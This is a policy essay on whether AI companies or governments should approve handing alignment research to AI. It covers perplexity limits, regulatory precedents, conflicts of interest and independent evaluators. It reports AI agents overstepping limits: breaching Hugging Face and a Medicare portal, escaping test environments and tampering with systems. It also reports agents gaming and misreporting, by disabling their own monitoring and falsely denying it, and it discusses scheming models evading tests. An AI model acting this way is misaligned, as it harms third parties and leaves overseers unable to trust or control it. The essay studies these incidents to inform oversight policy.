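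*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal, under which developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, and would then set the next limit. One such milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which Pachocki expects to become less dependable. This is another form of criteria agreed in advance, so nobody would have to start a debate about the condition for going further when a model approached the limit.

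Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, as Davidmanheim points out. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split the same text into more of them than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, but the first splits it into 125 tokens and the second into 150. Their losses per token are 0.8 and about 0.67. A rule that stops models with a loss below 0.7 per token would stop the second model and allow the first, although they are equally good. The companies could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts.

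In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss figures. Kaplan, its chief science officer, welcomes the idea of shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but thinks basing a limit on it has drawbacks that a complete system would have to make up for. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a lot in what they can do.

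Kaplan also gives a reason to doubt legal thresholds based on computing power. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. A law that applied only above 10^26 would have missed them. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, but the example shows how a threshold can become outdated while the law stays in force.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judge a simple perplexity limit good but weaker than other proposals. They worry that developers could game it by leaving a model bad at predicting something unimportant. For example, a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. They still consider a perplexity limit harder to game than a promise to write an adequate safety case, because there is a number to check.

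I would use a perplexity limit to warn governments that a much stronger model is coming, so that reviewers can get ready. Governments couldn't use it to judge whether the model is trustworthy, since a faithful model and a scheming one might predict text equally well.

### What if rivals don't slow down?

The usual objection is that a careful company or country will lose to a careless one. Carlsmith thinks people often assume too quickly that the incentives force everyone to race, and gives an example with made-up probabilities. In it, the chance of human extinction is 50% if you build superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes.

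Rushing lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if your rival is also rushing, but raises it from 10% to 50% if your rival is holding back. Each side's best move therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and both might slow down if each could see that the other had. Carlsmith adds that real rivals may not believe in the danger at all, in which case they would rush whatever anyone else did.

Within one country, a government can solve much of this problem by applying the same rule to everyone, which is why Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation. The companies can't solve it entirely by themselves, because some useful forms of coordination between them are, as Amodei notes, legally challenging and would need government support. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay,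 but The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* warns that getting every frontier developer to agree on how to slow down will be hard. If the companies need a government's help to coordinate a slowdown, the fact that governments decide slowly is a poor reason to leave the matter to the companies.

China is the harder case, because an American law doesn't bind Chinese developers. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's answer that the United States can restrain China in other ways, such as export controls on chips, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The figures above partly support this. If Gould and Bostock's 126-day delay applied only to American companies, it would use up about a third of a twelve-month lead, or about two-thirds of a six-month one. A single 30-day review would use much less. But several long reviews in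 a row could use up the whole lead, so a government that wants to be able to impose a long delay before a handoff should avoid wasting time on reviews of less important models.

### How quickly have governments decided before?

Silicon Valley Bank announced a large loss on Wednesday 8 March 2023, and its customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. On Friday a California regulator closed the bank and put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in charge. By Sunday evening, four days after the announcement, federal officials had promised that all depositors would get their money back. The officials could act so fast because they had staff whose regular job was closing banks, and because the law already let them seize a failing bank and, in an emergency, protect deposits above the insured limit.

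The same case suggests that continuous access may not be enough. The Federal Reserve already supervised the bank, and its own review found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't forced the bank to fix them quickly enough. Amodei bases his embedded evaluators partly on bank supervisors, which raises the question of who would have to act on their findings, and by when.

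The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against Covid-19 on 11 December 2020, 21 days after the companies applied. Congress had given the agency the power to issue emergency authorisations in 2004. The agency had also told developers in advance what it would want, including effectiveness of at least 50% and a median of two months' follow-up after vaccination. The companies' main trial had about 44,000 participants. Of the 170 who caught Covid-19 in the main analysis, 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine.

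The vaccine decision is the closest of these to a good handoff review. The company couldn't proceed without permission, the regulator had published its criteria, and the 21 days came at the end of months of work that both sides had planned for. But the FDA had a result that almost any statistician could interpret. Nobody can run a trial that counts how often an AI system betrays its developers after a handoff, so officials who copied the FDA's procedure would still have much weaker evidence.

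The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded quickly to the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX but took more than four months to ground the aircraft. The crash, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killed 189 people. Within ten days the FAA had ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions. In December its analysts estimated that the fault, if uncorrected, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, a second one in Ethiopia killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States followed on 13 March.

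The FAA had the same legal power to ground the plane in December as in March, and its analysts had already quantified the danger. But it had no rule for how much estimated risk was too much, and the plane could keep flying until someone decided to ground it. After the grounding, the plane could not carry passengers again until Boeing satisfied the FAA, which took 20 months.

A company with a one-month lead could not wait 20 months, and a government that knew this might feel pressure to approve a handoff it doubted. It would also have no visible disaster to justify a refusal. By the time officials acted quickly, the bank's customers were already withdrawing their money and two aircraft had crashed, whereas a handoff to a scheming AI system might look like a success for months. Officials would have to refuse based on test results and an estimate of risk, which is what the FAA had in December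 2018.

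## Are AI companies better judges, and would that give them the right to decide?

A company that approves a handoff would be judging a system it had made itself, whereas the FAA didn't build the 737 MAX. People who think governments are too ignorant or too slow for this decision usually assume that the company would do better, and they are partly right. But being the best available judge of a risk doesn't give a company the right to impose it on everyone else.

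### What the companies know

A frontier company is the better judge of most technical questions. It employs the people who trained the model and has the full training records. It also has enough computing power to test a theory about the model's behaviour by training another version differently. AISI lacked this kind of information, so it couldn't confirm its suspicion about why Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders.

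Companies also see their models at work every day. Anthropic points out that public benchmarks show a lot about what models can do, but not how much AI is speeding up AI development. On one benchmark, which tests whether models can reproduce research results, they went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to reaching the top of the scale fifteen months later. Finding out how that affected the pace of research requires looking inside a company. Anthropic estimates that its AI systems did 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, which no government could have measured from outside.

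Outside reviewers depend on the same internal evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The report relies substantially on evidence the public can't see, including Anthropic's own tests of AI research ability and its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR could assess it partly because Anthropic shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

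These advantages are mostly information and equipment, which a company can share or a law can require it to share. The skill of its staff is harder to transfer, but it helps less with the hardest parts of the decision. Even experienced researchers often disagree about those, as they did in the *TASTE* study.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when it told people

OpenAI has published more about its agents' misbehaviour in 2026 than any US law required, so its record is unusually easy to examine. In July its agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers for information they needed for a task. In August OpenAI published a report on the behaviour that led up to the break-in. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) describes agents that escaped restricted test environments, worked together, tampered with company systems and sometimes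 tried to conceal what they had done.

OpenAI then reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and found that an agent had also broken into an Australian government website in June. Someone had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

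Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released to the Australian parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
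| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for most of its first 54 days. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the Australian government, before writing to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public.

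OpenAI has apologised. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it accepts that its models had no authority to access the sites and that it should have handled its response better. It had wanted to finish investigating so it could give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), but it now thinks it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, when the company conceded it had botched its handling of the incident (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026)).

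This explanation is plausible and doesn't require bad intent, since researchers like to understand a problem before they describe it. But a government whose website has a security hole needs to know immediately, even if nobody yet knows what caused it. The same delay would be dangerous in a handoff, where people outside the company would need to hear about early signs of trouble while they could still act.

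The Australian government also handled the breach poorly. It seems to have learned of it only from OpenAI, and its staff took almost 36 hours to find the email and another eight days or so to tell the prime minister's office. The company was much better at finding the problem, which supports the objection. But OpenAI's delay, more than the government's, kept the people affected from learning of the breach.

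OpenAI also decided not to disclose a case in which its agents took over a German-language coding wiki. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how researchers traced the activity to mid-May and counted more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI said it didn't disclose the incident because it resembled others it had already shared. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks and kept quiet while facing criticism over Hugging Face. Both explanations could be true, and an outsider can't tell which mattered more.

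Fortune (2026) reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, though European law may have. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a serious incident to the AI Office, or two days for the most serious. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

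Public criticism seems to have had some effect. In early September, OpenAI acknowledged that it was past time to set standards for sharing such incidents. On 16 September it published a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. In one, according to the headline of Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026), an agent removed the "obligation to be subservient". Fortune reported that the number of published cases had risen to 19 by mid-October.

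METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents that METR found in public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's own reports on its models, and the other three come from an OpenAI blog post. The list mostly measures how much each company publishes, so it doesn't show which company's models behave worst. If companies decide alone, the evidence for judging their decisions will also be limited to what they choose to release, and the more open companies will look worse.

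### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI described two cases that bear more directly on a handoff. Its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied having done so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI said this might be "benign", with the agents just too persistent about finishing their tasks, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

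The benign explanation may be right, since many of the other incidents also look like an agent trying too hard to complete a task. But monitoring is one of the main things a company would rely on in the early stages of a handoff, so losing it matters even if the agent only switched it off to finish a task faster. OpenAI had the models, the records and the people who trained the models, but still couldn't explain what had happened. Officials would probably have done no better, but the company's advantage over them on this question was small.

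### Three disputed dismissals

In October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

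The researchers disagree. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers wrote in a joint letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also worried that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

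OpenAI hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Any AI company has good reasons to protect sensitive information, and a researcher can care about safety and still break a reasonable rule. But the dismissals could affect a handoff even if OpenAI was justified. If staff aren't sure what they may tell an outside assessor, some will say less than they should, and the assessor will miss things.

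Government testers can lose their jobs too. The director of CAISI, as the US testing centre was then called, lasted only four days in April. However, a company reviewing its own system gains commercially if its reviewers keep their doubts to themselves. Politicians often have other reasons to want good news, but they don't usually own the system being tested.

### How a competent judge can go wrong

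An AI company has a conflict of interest even if everyone there is honest, most simply because it gets much of the benefit of a handoff but would bear only part of the harm if the handoff failed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful handoff is worth $10 billion to a company and a failed one would cost it everything it has, $90 billion. On average, the company gains from going ahead if the chance of failure is below 10%. Now suppose that success is worth $100 billion to the whole world, including the company, but failure would cost the world $99.9 trillion. The world gains on average only if the chance of failure is below 0.1%.

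If the true chance is 2%, the company gains $8 billion on average by going ahead, and the world loses $1.9 trillion. The company could estimate that chance perfectly and still make a decision that is terrible for everyone else, so more technical skill wouldn't help.

Real managers care about more than their company's finances. A disaster would affect them too, and many of them took the job because they worry about AI. Waiting also harms the public, for example by delaying medical treatments. But as long as a company can't lose more than it owns, it has too little financial reason to avoid a disaster that would do far more damage than the company is worth.

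Commercial pressure can also distort the estimate. A company that wants to proceed may look harder for mistakes in a bad result than in a good one, and it may have a sensible reason each time it repeats a failed test. In the earlier example, 30% of untrustworthy models pass the test. If researchers repeat each failed test, up to three attempts in all, and count a single pass as success, about 66% of untrustworthy models will pass, provided the attempts are independent. If 20% of models are untrustworthy, as assumed before, a model that passes now has a 14% chance of being untrustworthy instead of 7%.

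People who think handing alignment research to AI would be reckless are also less likely to join a company that plans to do it, and more likely to leave one. Agreement among the remaining staff is therefore weaker evidence that the plan is safe than it appears to be, even if they are excellent researchers and sincere in their views.

Companies sometimes act against their commercial interests. OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic delayed its next model and raised its published estimate of the risk from misalignment. Those decisions deserve credit, but each company remained free to decide differently the next time, when a rival might be closer.

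### "What makes you boss?"

Even if a company were the most accurate and least biased judge available, it wouldn't follow that the company should decide. The philosopher David Estlund calls this inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy".

*Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) accepts that political questions can have right and wrong answers, and that some people know the answers better than others, but denies that this knowledge gives anyone authority. Estlund's reply to someone who knows better what should be done is that they might be correct, "but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more than their patients about medicine, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

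One of his examples is religion. Suppose one religion is true and has implications for what the law should be. If knowledge conferred authority, that religion's followers would be entitled to rule everyone else, including people who sincerely and reasonably doubt it. Most people reject this, even if they think their own religion is true.

Estlund argues instead that nobody may hold power over others without a justification that all "qualified" points of view could accept. A mistaken view can still be qualified, but a crazy or vicious one can't, so a Nazi's objection doesn't defeat an otherwise good justification. This requirement makes expert rule hard to justify, because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. They may also suspect that the experts share a bias nobody has found yet. Estlund only has to show that a reasonable person could suspect this, not that the suspicion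 is correct.

Knowledge still matters in Estlund's argument. He points out that if democracy were valuable only because it is fair, a coin flip would do just as well, since it also gives everybody an equal chance. He thinks democratic decisions have authority partly because the procedure tends to do better than chance. Similarly, a jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. So a government that judged handoffs no better than a coin flip couldn't use Estlund's argument to defend itself.

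In a 2006 Cato Unbound debate with Estlund, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that a majority bosses people around just as much as a panel of experts would. Estlund replied in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that some bosses are legitimate, but that "because I know best" isn't enough to make them so. Caplan answered in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is still a far better reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's appeal to what people could accept seems close to a circular defence of democracy.

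Caplan has a point, because a majority can be wrong. But his reply works only if the experts know best. In a handoff, the company's claim to know best is part of the dispute, and the public can't easily check it.

### The right to a competent decision

The best philosophical support for the objection is the competence principle, which Jason Brennan defends in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). Under this principle, it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, because of a decision made incompetently or by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body.

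Brennan starts with three juries that convict a defendant. One ignores the evidence, one relies on a conspiracy theory, and one convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. None of these verdicts should stand, even if the defendant is guilty. Each defendant has a right to a competent decision in their own case, even if most juries are good or the same jury did well in its other cases.

Brennan concludes that people should have to show some competence before they can vote, which most philosophers of democracy reject. But someone can accept the principle for regulators without accepting it for voters. The principle is a serious problem for a government that wants to control handoffs. If officials who don't understand AI forbid a company to use its own system, they are forcing an incompetent decision on it. The company seems to be in a different position, because it does research on its own computers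 and forces nobody to obey it.

That contrast is less clear than it looks. Brennan defends his principle partly by arguing that it is wrong to expose people to undue risk. His example is a physician who prescribes a drug chosen by a witch doctor. The physician has done something wrong even if the drug works and the patient could have refused it. A company that exposes everybody to a serious risk of losing control of AI can be criticized for the same reason, and the public can't opt out.

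Brennan also avoids the expert/boss fallacy. His principle disqualifies incompetent people from holding power, but it doesn't give that power to experts. He describes it as at best a necessary condition for holding power, not a sufficient one. So even if the principle disqualifies a government agency, the AI company doesn't automatically get to decide.

The principle might disqualify the company as well. It applies to each decision separately, so a generally competent company can't rely on its reputation if nobody has good evidence about this particular system. Munn quotes a 2016 version of the principle that also requires decision-makers to act in good faith. A conflict of interest might be disqualifying even without bad faith. Courts routinely remove jurors for bias without first proving that they would have voted dishonestly, and they wouldn't let someone who stood to profit from a conviction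 serve, however well that person understood the evidence.

A defender of the company could make stronger use of Brennan's argument. Brennan accepts, for the sake of argument, that restricting the vote would violate Estlund's requirement, but he thinks incompetent rule is the worse injustice. The defender could likewise admit that the company has no proper authority and still prefer it to an incompetent government.

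If those were the only two options, this would be a good argument, at least where the company was much more competent and its interests didn't distort its judgment. But Brennan makes the comparison on the assumption that no fairer third option exists, and a handoff does have other options. A government could require evidence from assessors who work for neither side, or refuse permission until someone competent has examined the system.

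*Authority and Expertise* gives another reason not to defer to the company. It argues that an expert's authority is justified by making up for the unreliability of the people who obey, and that this justification fails if obeying brings back very similar problems. Officials who deferred to a company because they couldn't evaluate an AI system would have to evaluate the company's assurances about that system instead, and they would be little better at that. People who defer to an AI system because they can't check its research have much the same problem.

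### People who never agreed to the risk

A patient can refuse an operation, and an investor can sell the company's shares. But Australians, whose government ran the Medicare portal, had no say in whether OpenAI should give an agent access to the internet without its usual safeguards. A handoff would expose far more people to a much larger risk, and most of them have never agreed to it.

Estlund doesn't think authority always requires actual consent, since hardly anyone has consented to their government. He suggests that authority can also exist where refusing consent would be morally wrong. Refusing to accept a decent system of criminal trials would plausibly be wrong, because everyone needs one. It is much harder to see why people would be wrong to refuse to let a private company decide how much danger they should face from its product, especially if independent assessment is available.

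A national government has a better claim, because its citizens can vote it out and its courts can overrule it. But if an American company loses control of an AI system, the consequences will extend to other countries, and people in Nigeria or Indonesia can't vote in American elections. Estlund's question therefore applies to the US government as well, which helps explain why some people want an international body to have a say. This doesn't strengthen the company's case, because people abroad have even less influence over its board than over the US government.

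### What incompetence rules out

The original argument was that governments judge badly, so the company should decide. The first half holds in a narrower form. Officials who can't design a good test or interpret the results shouldn't run the tests or overrule competent testers on a hunch. Brennan's principle supports this, and nothing in Estlund's argument contradicts it.

Those officials could still legitimately decide how much risk the public should bear. They could demand the training records, require independent testing and insist on hearing about a breach in less than 83 days. In the Medicare case, no one needed expertise in alignment to see that someone should have told Services Australia in August.

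A veto is the hardest case, because it uses force and depends on technical evidence. But refusing a handoff takes less knowledge than approving one. A jury can acquit without knowing who committed the crime, if the prosecution hasn't proved its case. Officials could likewise refuse because the company's evidence is too weak, without proving that the system is dangerous. They would still need enough expertise, their own or someone else's, to recognise strong evidence. Otherwise they would refuse every system, good or bad, and their decisions would be no better than those of the jury that ignored the trial.

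## Can governments borrow the expertise they lack?

Officials who can't recognise strong evidence can rely on someone who can. Courts call expert witnesses, and tax authorities trust accounts that private firms have audited. To assess a handoff, a government could use evaluators who work inside the AI companies, research centres it funds, private auditors it licenses, or another country's testing institute. These arrangements differ in who pays the experts, what they may see, what they may publish and who makes the final decision.

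### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators get closest to the evidence, because an AI company lets them work in its offices with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a six-person METR team this kind of access. Anthropic likens the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto the team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, see less and have less freedom to publish.

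Anthropic doesn't want to publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Independent evaluators read that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic considers evaluators independent if they hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the assessors' terms. Two of the assessors also published accounts: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

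| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
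| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December |

Apollo is investigating much of what a government would want to know about hidden aims, but the terms of its investigation limit what anyone outside OpenAI will learn. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

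Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power and approves the staff. OpenAI also decides whether to grant any further access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce's team can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement forbids the team to publish results about such models. A company could hand its alignment research to that kind of model. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the agreement does not provide for any government to receive them.

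Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected to the limits on access in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees, who could point out what an outsider had missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

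### The White House Accord

Both companies also made a voluntary promise to the US government, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration unveiled the accord on 29 September, when the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards.

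The Accord is loose about whether evaluators must be embedded in the companies. As Anthropic summarises it, the companies pledged to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". Amodei says it advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but an auditor who only visits occasionally also seems to satisfy the pledge. OpenAI presents its four narrower arrangements as fulfilling the Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible even though they fall short of Altman's promise. The White House is considering binding rules, but until it adopts them, a company can pick a weak assessor without breaking the law.

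None of these assessors works for a government. METR partners with AISI, belongs to a consortium that NIST set up, and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so officials can draw on its general knowledge. But when METR works inside a company, its agreement with that company governs who may see what it learns.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

The best test so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. A government would want to know this too, because it indicates how much research AI systems already do and how soon a stronger model might arrive.

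The work was fairly small, occupying the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models and learned when staff had started using them. METR didn't ask to test those models itself.

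The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave a ratio of 1.4.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If both estimates are right, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, but Anthropic's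 staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI.

METR also asked staff how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. The average answer in October was about 12 times. METR treated these informal polls as very loose evidence. Personal productivity also differs from the pace of research, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for the training run.

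### The evidence behind the redactions

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe where they mattered. Anthropic said it redacted the evidence because the information could help other developers go faster.

The public evidence alone fits both a slight acceleration and nearly a tripling, so an official who wants to know whether the true figure is above two has to trust METR's judgment of material the official can't see. Brinsa reports that METR itself said readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

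The access still revealed more than Anthropic's public statements had. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

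Liam Byrne, the chair of a British House of Commons committee, then wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the unredacted assessment. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to provide it but accepting that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) responded the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that could read it in private.

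I think Byrne is right about that. Anthropic worries that rival developers would learn from the details, and a secure reading room in Westminster would mostly prevent it. Commons committees can formally demand documents, but they have little practical power to force an American company to comply. The US Congress can subpoena such a company, and Mowshowitz has urged it to do so.

### When could a government use such findings?

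A government would first need the complete findings and the evidence for them, confidentially if necessary. It would also need to be able to ask the evaluators further questions. METR set out to measure acceleration, but an official deciding about a handoff would also want to know, for example, whether people still check the alignment research that AI systems do. Under the present agreements, the company can refuse access to whatever the evaluators would need to answer such a question.

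The evaluators' position would have to be secure too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

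METR's record suggests that these ties haven't silenced it. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a weak survey of its staff. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. METR can criticise Anthropic for as long as Anthropic gives it access, and an evaluator who expects to need access again next year has a reason to hold back some criticism. A law could remove that reason by guaranteeing access and forbidding the company to dismiss an evaluator without the government's consent.

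To affect a handoff, evaluators' findings must also reach the government while the company is still waiting for permission. METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date its review gives for them. At the pace METR reports elsewhere, the length of task that AI can complete roughly doubles in that time.

Governments also lack an agreed standard to compare the findings with. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence so that researchers can work out standards together. A confidential copy would let officials check METR's reasoning but would do little to help develop those standards, so a government should press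 for publication of whatever wouldn't help attackers or rivals.

### Research centres that the government pays

The United States has long paid private, mostly non-profit research centres to do technical work that its agencies can't easily do themselves. Well-known ones include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Their employees aren't civil servants, so the centres can pay above government salary scales.

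The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department choose some of these centres to assess frontier models under Executive Order 14409. The government would pay for the assessments, and federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from the developers they would be judging. They also have secure buildings and existing contracts. An extra assessor would add time and cost, which the Federation considers manageable.

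For a handoff, this is better than letting a company pick and approve its own assessors, but the centres in the proposal mostly have experience in cybersecurity and other AI work. They would have to hire or subcontract alignment experts from the same small pool that METR, AISI and the companies use. Under a voluntary order, a centre would see only what the developer chose to show the government. It would also depend on the Defense Department for income, which could make its staff reluctant to embarrass the department.

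The centres would probably publish little if they worked with the order's secret tests. Their findings would help the officials in charge, but legislators and outside researchers would have trouble checking them. The government could reduce this problem by commissioning separate reports on alignment, with a public version of each.

### Private auditors with a licence

In a 2019 paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators for AI. In their scheme, the government sets a target, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and the private regulators design the tests and rules to meet it. Every AI company has to buy the services of a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The government checks whether each regulator is meeting the target and can take away its licence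 if it fails.

The company pays its private regulator, which gets whatever access the licence requires. The government doesn't judge individual models, so it needs fewer experts, and competition gives the private regulators a reason to invent cheaper and better tests. This might work well for self-driving cars, where officials can count crashes. It is a poor fit for handing alignment research to AI systems, because officials have nothing comparable to count, so a bad regulator could keep its licence.

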